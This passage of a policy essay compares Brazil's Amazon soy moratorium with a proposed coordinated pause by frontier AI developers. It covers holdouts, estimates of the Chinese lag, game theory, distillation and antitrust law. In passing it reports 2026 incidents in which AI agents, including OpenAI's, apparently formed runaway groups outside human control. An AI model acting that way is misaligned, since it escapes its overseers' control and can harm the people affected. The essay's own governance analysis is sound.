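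If the pact did save 18,000 square kilometres of Amazon forest in ten years, subtracting 43 to 50 percent would leave about 9,000 to 10,300 square kilometres. Rausch and colleagues accept that some pressure may have moved to the Cerrado, but they still rank the pact above every other voluntary supply-chain policy.

In Brazilian cattle ranching, forest clearing shifted from some ranches to others. *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) found that ranches that had registered their boundaries early cleared less after the agreements. But other ranches, which could still sell their cattle through monitored ones, cleared more, and the study found no overall effect.

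Palm oil growers dropped by the big traders could try selling to companies without NDPE pledges. Chain Reaction Research, which studied the financial risks of deforestation, estimated in 2017 that companies with pledges had 74 percent of Southeast Asia's refining capacity, leaving about a quarter with other companies. Rausch and colleagues fear something similar in soy now that the shared pact has ended. A trader could sell deforestation-free beans to customers that require them and beans from newly cleared land to everyone else, which would satisfy those customers without saving any forest.

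### Why one holdout matters more in AI

Even on the worst of these estimates, the soy pact kept half of its benefit. Clearing a hectare in the Cerrado cancels out a hectare saved in the Amazon, but the rest of the saved forest is still there. If campaigners fear an AI system that nobody can control, a pause by four developers out of five is little comfort, because the fifth could still build one.

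Suppose the leading developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months. The best developer outside the pause is six months behind, so it would get there in 18. If the leaders pause for three months, they get there in 15 months, delaying the danger by three months. If they pause for two years, the outsider gets there first, in 18 months, so the danger is delayed by only six months. No pause can delay the danger by more than the outsider's lag unless the outsider slows down too.

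A partial pact works better against harms that grow with the number of companies taking risks. Each of the summer's incidents involved one company's models, so fewer companies training such models would probably mean fewer incidents. A campaign concerned mainly with accidents of that size could tolerate a few holdouts, as the soy traders did.

### Who would stay outside?

A campaign that works through Western customers, staff and suppliers would have little influence over Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Open-weight models are also a problem, because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers have no subscription to cancel, and nobody can recall the model once it is out. But a campaign could reach some of the companies that make these models, such as Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

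State projects would be the hardest for a campaign to influence, because they need no customers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies had long wanted to use AI for attack and defence. Outsiders cannot measure how far behind a secret project is, because it releases no model for them to test.

Companies are easier to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a closed model on public sale first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of test results. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

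Even 64 days may overstate Kimi's lag at launch. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. The gap to that date is 52 days. On a second index that day, Kimi scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

Other estimates are longer. The four-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months, though its figures exclude the newest models. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that Chinese models were six months to a year behind, according to 凤凰网's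 *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026). Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

The last column of the table shows how much of each lead a six-week delay would use up.

| Estimate | Lag | Share used by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days | 66% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days | 45% |
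| Chinese open-weight models (Mozilla) | 4 months | 35% |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 20% |
| Chinese models (Amodei, Clark) | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 23% |

Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead on Amodei's figure, and nearly half on the latest Kimi figure. The figures differ partly because Raschka counts only models on public sale, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Amodei and Clark can see at least Anthropic's private models. Developers can also train a model to do well on tests, so a follower's score may overstate its ability.

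These shares are based on the assumption that a six-week delay sets progress back six weeks. If the delay sets progress back only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's delay, it uses up less than 5 percent of even the shortest lead in the table, but it also gains very little time.

A holdout in the United States would be a more immediate problem than one in China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model with the same score when Kimi came out. If Google stayed out of a pact, the other two would have almost no lead over it to use up during a pause.

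### Would the followers slow down too?

Followers may keep up partly because they have someone to copy. In a method called distillation, a developer sends a leading model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories have done this through thousands of fake accounts and have also used smuggled chips and rented American computing power in other countries.

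tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think people should ask how big the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. Besides distillation and smuggled chips, the American share includes training tasks that they buy, secrets that spies or returning employees bring home, and help from American models in doing the research.

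Suppose half of a follower's speed comes from copying, and the leaders stop today. The outsider that is six months behind can keep copying until it catches up in six months. It then has to cover the remaining 12 months' worth of progress at half speed, which takes 24 months. It reaches the dangerous level after 30 months instead of 18, so a long enough pause delays that level by 18 months instead of six. A six-week pause doesn't benefit from this effect, because the follower still has plenty to copy when the pause ends.

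Nobody knows whether half is the right figure. Chinese developers stay close with much less hardware, as one would expect if they were copying. According to a forecast that Anthropic cites, chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. But talented researchers and more efficient methods could also explain why Chinese developers keep up.

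The essay *America First* draws on a rough breakdown of these causes by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, and finds it "very plausible" that pacing American companies would slow open models elsewhere. It acknowledges uncertainty about how confident Leech is. Anthropic, which reported the fake accounts, wants the government to crack down on copying, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Testing how much copying matters would require a pause long enough for a follower to catch up. If the follower then kept improving as fast as before, that would show copying had mattered little.

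How quickly followers catch up also depends on the kind of pause. A developer that stops training but keeps selling its best model gives followers a fixed target and time to copy it. A hold on releases would give them less to copy, although the leaders' own research could continue. Tilmanr and Schaeffer would rather tackle distillation directly, since it seems both important and fixable. Theft would be a greater threat to the lead. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead of several months would be "functionally illusory" if China could steal a model's parameters overnight.

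### The choice between joining and cheating

If two developers must each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do, there are four possible outcomes. The table ranks them for one developer, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first column of numbers shows the rankings in a prisoner's dilemma, and the second shows them in an assurance game.

| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
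|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| It continues while its rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| It pauses while its rival continues | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses and 2 rather than 1 if the rival continues. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. In the assurance game, a developer still does better by continuing if its rival continues, but it does better by pausing if its rival pauses, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

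If we treat the ranks as amounts, we can calculate how much a developer must trust its rival for pausing to be the better choice. Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. In the assurance game, pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, p has to be above 80 percent.

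More rivals make this harder. Suppose a single holdout spoils the pause, and a developer thinks each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of pausing. With four American rivals, the chance that all of them pause is 66 percent, which is enough in the milder case but not in the disaster case. Adding three Chinese developers lowers the chance to 48 percent, which is not enough in either case.

A conditional pledge, such as the one the Anthropic Institute came close to making in June, removes each signatory's worst outcome, pausing alone, provided everyone keeps their word. That is enough in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a developer still gets 4 for continuing while the others pause and 3 for pausing with them, so it would gain by signing and carrying on in secret.

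Catching cheats can change that. Suppose the numbers are monthly payoffs during a six-month pause, and the others resume as soon as they discover a breach. An honest developer gets 3 a month, or 18 in total. A cheat gets 4 a month until the others find out and 2 a month afterwards. If they find out after one month, it ends up with 14. It comes out ahead only if it can hide for more than three months. (This is a little generous to the pact, because a cheat keeps whatever it learned in secret.)

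Axios cites the employees' letter as evidence for the prisoner's dilemma. The letter's signatories say that competitive pressure prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone, but that would be true in both games, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in each. A developer would act differently in the two games only after its rivals had verifiably stopped, which has not happened yet. The companies may also differ from one another, and one that preferred to cheat would be enough to make the rest nervous.

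### The China objection

David Sacks and other prominent technology figures argued in response to the September statements that a slowdown would just let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Amodei accepts much of this argument. In September he wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of the American lead over authoritarian states. If American companies slow down by more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead, take the risks the Americans had avoided and perhaps dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. This limit allows a slowdown of six weeks, but not the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk, because he estimates that the lead is rarely that long.

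Lifland concludes that a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small probably requires a deal with China. He wants a pause before that deal, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

Others doubt that the lead matters as much as Amodei thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. A slightly better model is not enough to build drones, which also take minerals, factories and trained engineers. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likewise questions the assumption that China will win at putting AI to use if its models come close to American ones. These criticisms are fair but not entirely reassuring, because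 factories are one of China's strengths and it might get more military use out of a small lead than the United States would.

A very large American lead could be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. Anthropic, by contrast, hopes that export controls and action against copying will give democracies "a commanding lead by 2028". A longer lead would give American companies more time to spend on safety, but the measures that produce it may make China less willing to negotiate.

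### Is a short pause still worth having?

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States can afford to slow down because its real advantage is compute. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Experiments do not speed up in proportion to the number of chips, so Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. At that rate, it would gain 0.9 weeks on its rival every week and make up a six-week delay in less than seven weeks.

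If American companies already had that advantage, however, their lead should be growing quickly, and public test scores do not show this. Parrack suggests that Chinese companies may be keeping up by copying, or that the advantage may come later because compute speeds up research only as AI does more of the work. The argument also assumes that export controls hold and that China does not pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

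Rushing can also waste time. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided some of these setbacks might slow a developer only a little overall, or not at all.

The simplest case for a short Western pause doesn't depend on China's cooperation. The leading Western developers would probably reach a dangerous capability first, so pausing them would delay the danger by up to the length of their lead. They could use the time to secure their models against theft, which would otherwise wipe out that lead. But they can use each week of the lead only once, and a week may be more useful later, when the models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from them.

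A pact could protect its members by letting them resume if an outsider came too close. This might make joining easier, but the threshold would be hard to choose. If members could resume once an outsider was within 60 days on Raschka's measure, Kimi would have been within four days of that threshold when Moonshot released its weights.

### Signs of Chinese interest

China's foreign ministry gave the first official reaction to Amodei's September essay, and it was hostile, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called his remarks about China "groundless". But Amodei had called both for slower development and for holding China back, and the Chinese reaction was mainly to the second. That reaction is weak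 evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer for both sides to stop.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) expect China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. A simple pause would keep China in second place while it lasts, so a mutual pause is worth less to a follower than to a leader. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, which would make continuing development less attractive to China.

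Some signs are more encouraging. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about using AI widely, in factories, hospitals and schools. A pause that left existing models on sale would interfere with that goal much less than with Anthropic's plans. Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, though, and DeepSeek's founder has said he aims to build human-level AI. Some leading Chinese scientists share the safety concern. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several joined Western colleagues in saying that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

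The US and Chinese governments have also begun to cooperate a little. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Clark thinks Chinese models have not yet produced runaway groups of agents because they are too "stupid", and that China will face the same risks as the West within months. If a Chinese company's agents did what OpenAI's did in July, officials in Beijing might become more interested in a slowdown, as officials in Washington did.

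## Would the pact be legal, and would governments let it last?

Governments would have to tolerate any pact among AI developers, whether or not Chinese developers joined. The soy pact lasted almost twenty years with support from Brazil's federal government, then collapsed once state politicians made membership expensive. AI developers could run into legal trouble much sooner, because American law is especially strict about competitors agreeing to produce less.

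### How the soy pact came apart

Farmers' groups had complained for years when, in 2024, lawmakers in Mato Grosso, Brazil's top soy state, passed a law that withheld tax incentives and public land from companies in agreements stricter than Brazilian law. A large trader could hardly avoid the state, which grew about 51 million tonnes of soy in 2025, more than Argentina (The Star, *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact*, 2025). Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws.

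The law did not forbid the pact, and traders could stay in it if they paid more tax. State auditors estimated that traders had received tax incentives worth about 4.7 billion reais between 2019 and 2024, including about 1.5 billion each for ADM and Bunge. That is roughly $50 million a year for each company. Both made more than $1 billion in profit in 2024, so Mato Grosso needed to threaten only a few percent of their profits.

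Brazil's antitrust agency, CADE, also challenged the pact. In August 2025, after a complaint from the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress, it opened a cartel case against two trade associations and 30 exporters, arguing that competitors had agreed on conditions for buying soy. It ordered them to stop auditing suppliers and sharing lists while it investigated, which would have ended the common monitoring that the cattle agreements never had. A convicted company could be fined up to 20 percent of a year's turnover.

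A court in Brasília lifted the order a week later, and in September CADE's board agreed to let the pact run until the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025). Flávio Dino, a Supreme Court judge, then froze every case about the pact, including CADE's.

The tax law was harder to escape. Dino had suspended it in December 2024, but four months later he allowed its main provision to take effect on 1 January 2026 (recorded in another judge's vote, Fachin 2025). On 5 January, the governor of Mato Grosso announced that the traders' association, Abiove, and several major traders were leaving the pact (The Cattle Site, *Brazil soy traders move to exit Amazon deforestation pact*, 2026). The cartel case was on hold by then, so the tax law better explains why they left that week.

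On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on the pact and the state laws together. Six of the nine judges who voted held that the pact was constitutional, and the court ordered an end to the cases against it (Richter, 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). The other three thought CADE should decide. But the court let states keep denying incentives to the pact's members, provided the states gave notice.

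Dino called this an "idea of balance". He reasoned that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, and the state need not reward them for it. Edson Fachin, the court's president, objected that governments should not use taxes to penalise greener practices (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio” de Dino*).

CADE had closed its investigation by 21 August, according to MLex's *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The pact is therefore legal in Brazil, but the traders show little sign of returning. Sá Pessoa's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026) reports that Abiove welcomed the ruling and referred to the pact in the past tense. Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any successor.

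### What the forest may lose

Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the pact will cause 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. They based this on the earlier estimate of how much the pact had reduced clearing. The central figure is about 17 percent of the forest area the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade, and the clearing would release roughly as much carbon dioxide as Canada emits in a year.

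Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, disputes the forecast. It says official deforestation alerts fell by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, while the pact was breaking down (Bouças, 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). But the traders were still members for about half of that period, and newly cleared land usually takes several seasons to become a soy field. Deforestation could also have fallen for other reasons and still be higher than it would have been under the pact.

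The forecast has weaknesses too. It assumes the pact would have saved forest in the next ten years much as it did in its first ten, and leaves out the Amazon's growing biofuel industry. Two of its authors work for Greenpeace and WWF, which helped run the pact.

### Why the buyers did not save it

The 2006 campaign relied on pressure from European brands, when most of the soy went to Europe. By 2025, the European Union took 19 percent of the Amazon's soy and China took 30 percent, according to Global Canopy. European companies could still complain, but losing their business had become less of a threat.

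After CADE's order, 28 European food retailers asked the largest traders to keep the 2008 cutoff date, but the traders left the pact anyway. Ten campaign groups then blamed the buyers, arguing in Mighty Earth's *Global coalition ups pressure to save Amazon Soy Moratorium* that they had taken the pact for granted, left the work to traders and never helped to make it more formal. The European Union had meanwhile weakened and delayed its law against imports from deforested land, so traders had less to fear from leaving.

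The pact's success may also have hurt it. By then soy rarely replaced forest directly, so campaigners had no new scandal to show shoppers. Most of the traders that left also still had their own pledges to reduce deforestation, which probably sounded similar to the pact to anyone who did not follow the details.

The strongest foreign reaction came from the United States, but too late. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law as grounds for a 25 percent tariff on Brazil, arguing that the law gave Brazilian producers an unfair advantage by discouraging companies from protecting forests.

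An AI pause could lose support in the same way. If it prevented incidents like those of July 2026, people might forget why they had wanted it, while companies would still be losing sales and the government would still be worried about China.

### What American antitrust law forbids

CADE took 19 years to bring a case against the soy traders. AI developers could expect one sooner, because their pact would limit what the members themselves produce.

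Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They usually judge an agreement under the "rule of reason", weighing its harms to competition against its benefits to competition. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se". Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the court will not consider their reasons for making it.

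Agreements to fix prices are the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another. If three oil companies agree to pump less, the price of oil rises just as if they had fixed it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could view a coordinated pause the same way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

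The penalties are severe. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and managers can go to prison. Customers and state attorneys general can also sue, and customers who win collect three times their losses. If a court found that a three-month pause had let Anthropic charge 5 percent more than it otherwise could, the overcharge would be about $0.8 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion, its figure for the third quarter of 2026. The tripled damages would be about $2.4 billion, nearly all of that quarter's adjusted operating profit. Each member could also be liable for the damage the others caused.

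The developers would reply that they had paused for safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work, a plausible concern for structures such as bridges. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its field.

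### Four ways to pause together

The legal risk to developers depends on how they arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a scheme that starts only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose Google finds that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Google stops training the model, restricts access to similar models and holds back related research. It then notifies the other developers, and they do the same with their similar models. Researchers work out what went wrong and add protections, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

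The scheme leaves hard questions open, such as which models count as "similar" and how badly a model must fail to trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but one set too high would miss dangerous models. Members would also have to stop publishing open-weight frontier models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

They describe four versions of the scheme. The table combines them with Felstead's view of the legal risk.

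| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low | Any developer can carry on |
| Agreement | It has promised its rivals | High | Courts may treat it as a cartel |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor requires it | Lower, but still real | One company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Law | The government requires it | Very low | A legislature has to act first |

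In the voluntary version, campaigners could press each company separately to make the same promise. A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, and companies that respond independently to the same public pressure have not made one. Campaigners could do this fairly safely, since the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects peaceful political boycotts by consumers. But the result would resemble the palm oil pledges, which nobody has shown to work.

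The second version is closest to the soy pact. Developers would agree on what triggers a pause, tell one another when the trigger occurs, check that everyone has stopped and penalise anyone who has not. Felstead mainly argues that these features, which make a pause reliable, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. In its case against the soy traders, for example, CADE targeted the working group's audits, lists and reports, without which the traders could not have enforced their rule.

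Felstead thinks the pact is easier to defend if each developer signs a contract only with a shared auditor. If Google's model fails, the auditor tells OpenAI to pause, and the two companies never have to speak. But courts can treat such an arrangement as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a company in the middle. If OpenAI signed only because it knew that Google had signed too, a court could conclude that they had agreed with each other.

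The same law would apply to cloud and chip companies. Amazon may generally choose its customers, much as Dino said of soy traders. But if Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to cut off OpenAI, they would risk a lawsuit over a group boycott, particularly because Google competes with OpenAI.

Even a public offer to pause carries some legal risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors how the company would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic's offer in June to pause if others did has a similar structure. It concerned safety, not prices, and no agency is known to have objected, but a cautious lawyer might have preferred different wording.

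### Could a pause survive in court?

Felstead does not claim that a coordinated pause is certainly illegal, and no court has ruled on one. A court might be more sympathetic if the pause started only after a failed test and outsiders monitored it. The possible harm from AI is also much greater than in earlier cases, and it would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. That argument has some force, but a collapsing bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer, and the Supreme Court still ruled against the engineers.

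Another defence is that companies are allowed to set safety standards together. Industry groups write standards for electrical wiring and building materials, and courts generally judge these under the rule of reason if the process is fair. A ban on training until July would be easier for campaigners to explain to the public, but a ban on training models above a certain size without specified protections would look more like a safety standard. Developers could still compete on price, quality and how quickly they met the standard.

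Developers could also argue that they were only delaying new models while still selling the old ones. This probably wouldn't help much. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, although it did not accuse them of selling fewer cars, and the carmakers settled. AI developers would be delaying something dangerous rather than something that made their products safer, but they would still be rivals agreeing to slow down a technology.

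The soy ruling offers only limited encouragement. Brazil's Supreme Court decided that the pact was compatible with the constitution. CADE closed its case because the court told it to, without deciding whether the traders had acted as a cartel. Three judges thought the competition question belonged to CADE. The evidence that the pact had not affected soy prices would also be hard to match in AI, where a pause might well keep prices up.

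The prospect of a long lawsuit may discourage companies even if they would eventually win. Felstead expects a company's lawyers to ask whether it wants to spend years defending a pause, and they may have good reason to advise against it. (Companies can also use this as an excuse. A developer that does not want to pause can blame antitrust law and sound sorry about it.)

### How developers could get permission

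In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may work together. They have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants the guidance to describe when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. That would make a pause less risky, but it would not bind courts, state attorneys general or customers.

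Developers could also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department under its business review procedure, and the department would state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The answer would settle the federal government's position for a while, but it would have the same limits as guidance.

A law would offer much better protection. If Congress ordered developers to stop when their models crossed a certain threshold, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though in June he saw no sign that such a law was imminent. More modestly, Congress could allow supervised pacts without ordering anyone to join. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Officials used it in 2020 to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and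 other medical equipment.

Competitors are generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition, so AI companies have a legal reason as well as political ones to address their proposals to Washington. The September statements in which four company leaders endorsed a slower pace set no shared limit or date. This reduced their legal risk but made them disappointing as a pact.

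European law would also apply, because the developers sell in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development", which the pact is meant to slow. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

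But Europe has a more explicit exemption than the United States. The companies would have to show that their agreement brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are necessary and that enough competition remains. The Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how some environmental and social agreements can qualify. A temporary pause with a clear safety purpose might also qualify, but the companies would have to prove its benefits, which would mostly be the prevention of disasters.

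### Is the American government a helper or an opponent?

The federal government has recently given limited help. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

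Because SpaceX owns xAI, those six companies include all five American frontier developers and the largest chip designer. A coordinated pause would need almost the same members. The auditors could also help a pact by checking whether training has stopped, since they will already know the companies. But safety teams and audits do not slow anything down by themselves, and the companies choose whom to hire.

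The accord would not protect a pause from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and gone along. A friendly administration could decline to prosecute, but the next one could prosecute, and customers could sue in the meantime.

Proposals in Congress range from Senator Sanders's call for a forced pause to a milder bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. That rule might stop one dangerous model, but it would not pause the industry. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which may make a stronger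 law more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

The government could also turn against a pact. Military and intelligence agencies want the best models, and many officials worry that China would catch up during a pause. The Pentagon's threat to end Anthropic's contract in February failed because the contract was worth little to the company, but governments have other ways to penalize companies for pausing.

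Many American states, for example, exempt data centres from sales tax. If a state with a 6 percent sales tax withdrew the exemption from any developer that joined a pause, a company planning to buy $10 billion worth of chips there would owe $600 million. That is about twelve times what ADM was getting from Mato Grosso each year. The company could build elsewhere more easily than a soy trader could, but chips already in place are hard to move.

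An administration that opposed a pause could bring an antitrust case without a new law. The developers would then have to defend a pact that cost them money. Most would probably give it up, as the soy traders did when less money was at stake.

### Do voluntary pacts lead to laws?

If only a law can make a coordinated pause clearly legal, a voluntary pact may matter mainly for its effect on legislation. Supporters think a pact prepares the way for a law by showing that the rule is workable and giving inspectors practice. Companies that already follow the rule also have a reason to want a law, since it would bind their competitors.

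AI developers began publishing their own safety policies in 2023, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish such policies and follow them. Lawmakers found it easier to make companies keep promises like the ones they had already made than to invent a new system. But a law based on existing practice may copy its weaknesses. SB 53 lets developers set many of their own thresholds, much as the Seoul commitments did.

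Critics worry that a pact would reduce the pressure to pass a law. If the companies appear to have solved the problem, legislators can move on, and companies can argue that regulation is unnecessary. For example, Congress passed no federal law on police use of face recognition during the year Amazon first set for its halt on police use of its software.

The soy pact offers evidence for both sides. The state joined it, and a 2023 decree authorised the environment ministry to publish a list of farms without deforestation after 2008. Rausch and colleagues think this list could form the basis of a successor pact. They also argue that voluntary pacts can protect forests when governments weaken the law, as several Brazilian politicians are now trying to do.

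But in almost twenty years Brazil never turned the traders' rule into law. The pact may not be the reason, because a farm lobby strong enough to destroy a voluntary rule could probably have blocked a compulsory one. Still, when Mato Grosso withdrew the tax incentives, no federal law required traders to keep refusing soy from legally cleared land.

An AI pact would have less time to become law than the soy pact did, because a long pause would cost its members far more. Campaigners could ask developers to promise a short pause and to support a specific bill before the pause ended. The developers could lobby together for that bill with little legal risk, even if their lawyers would not let them sign on to the pause.
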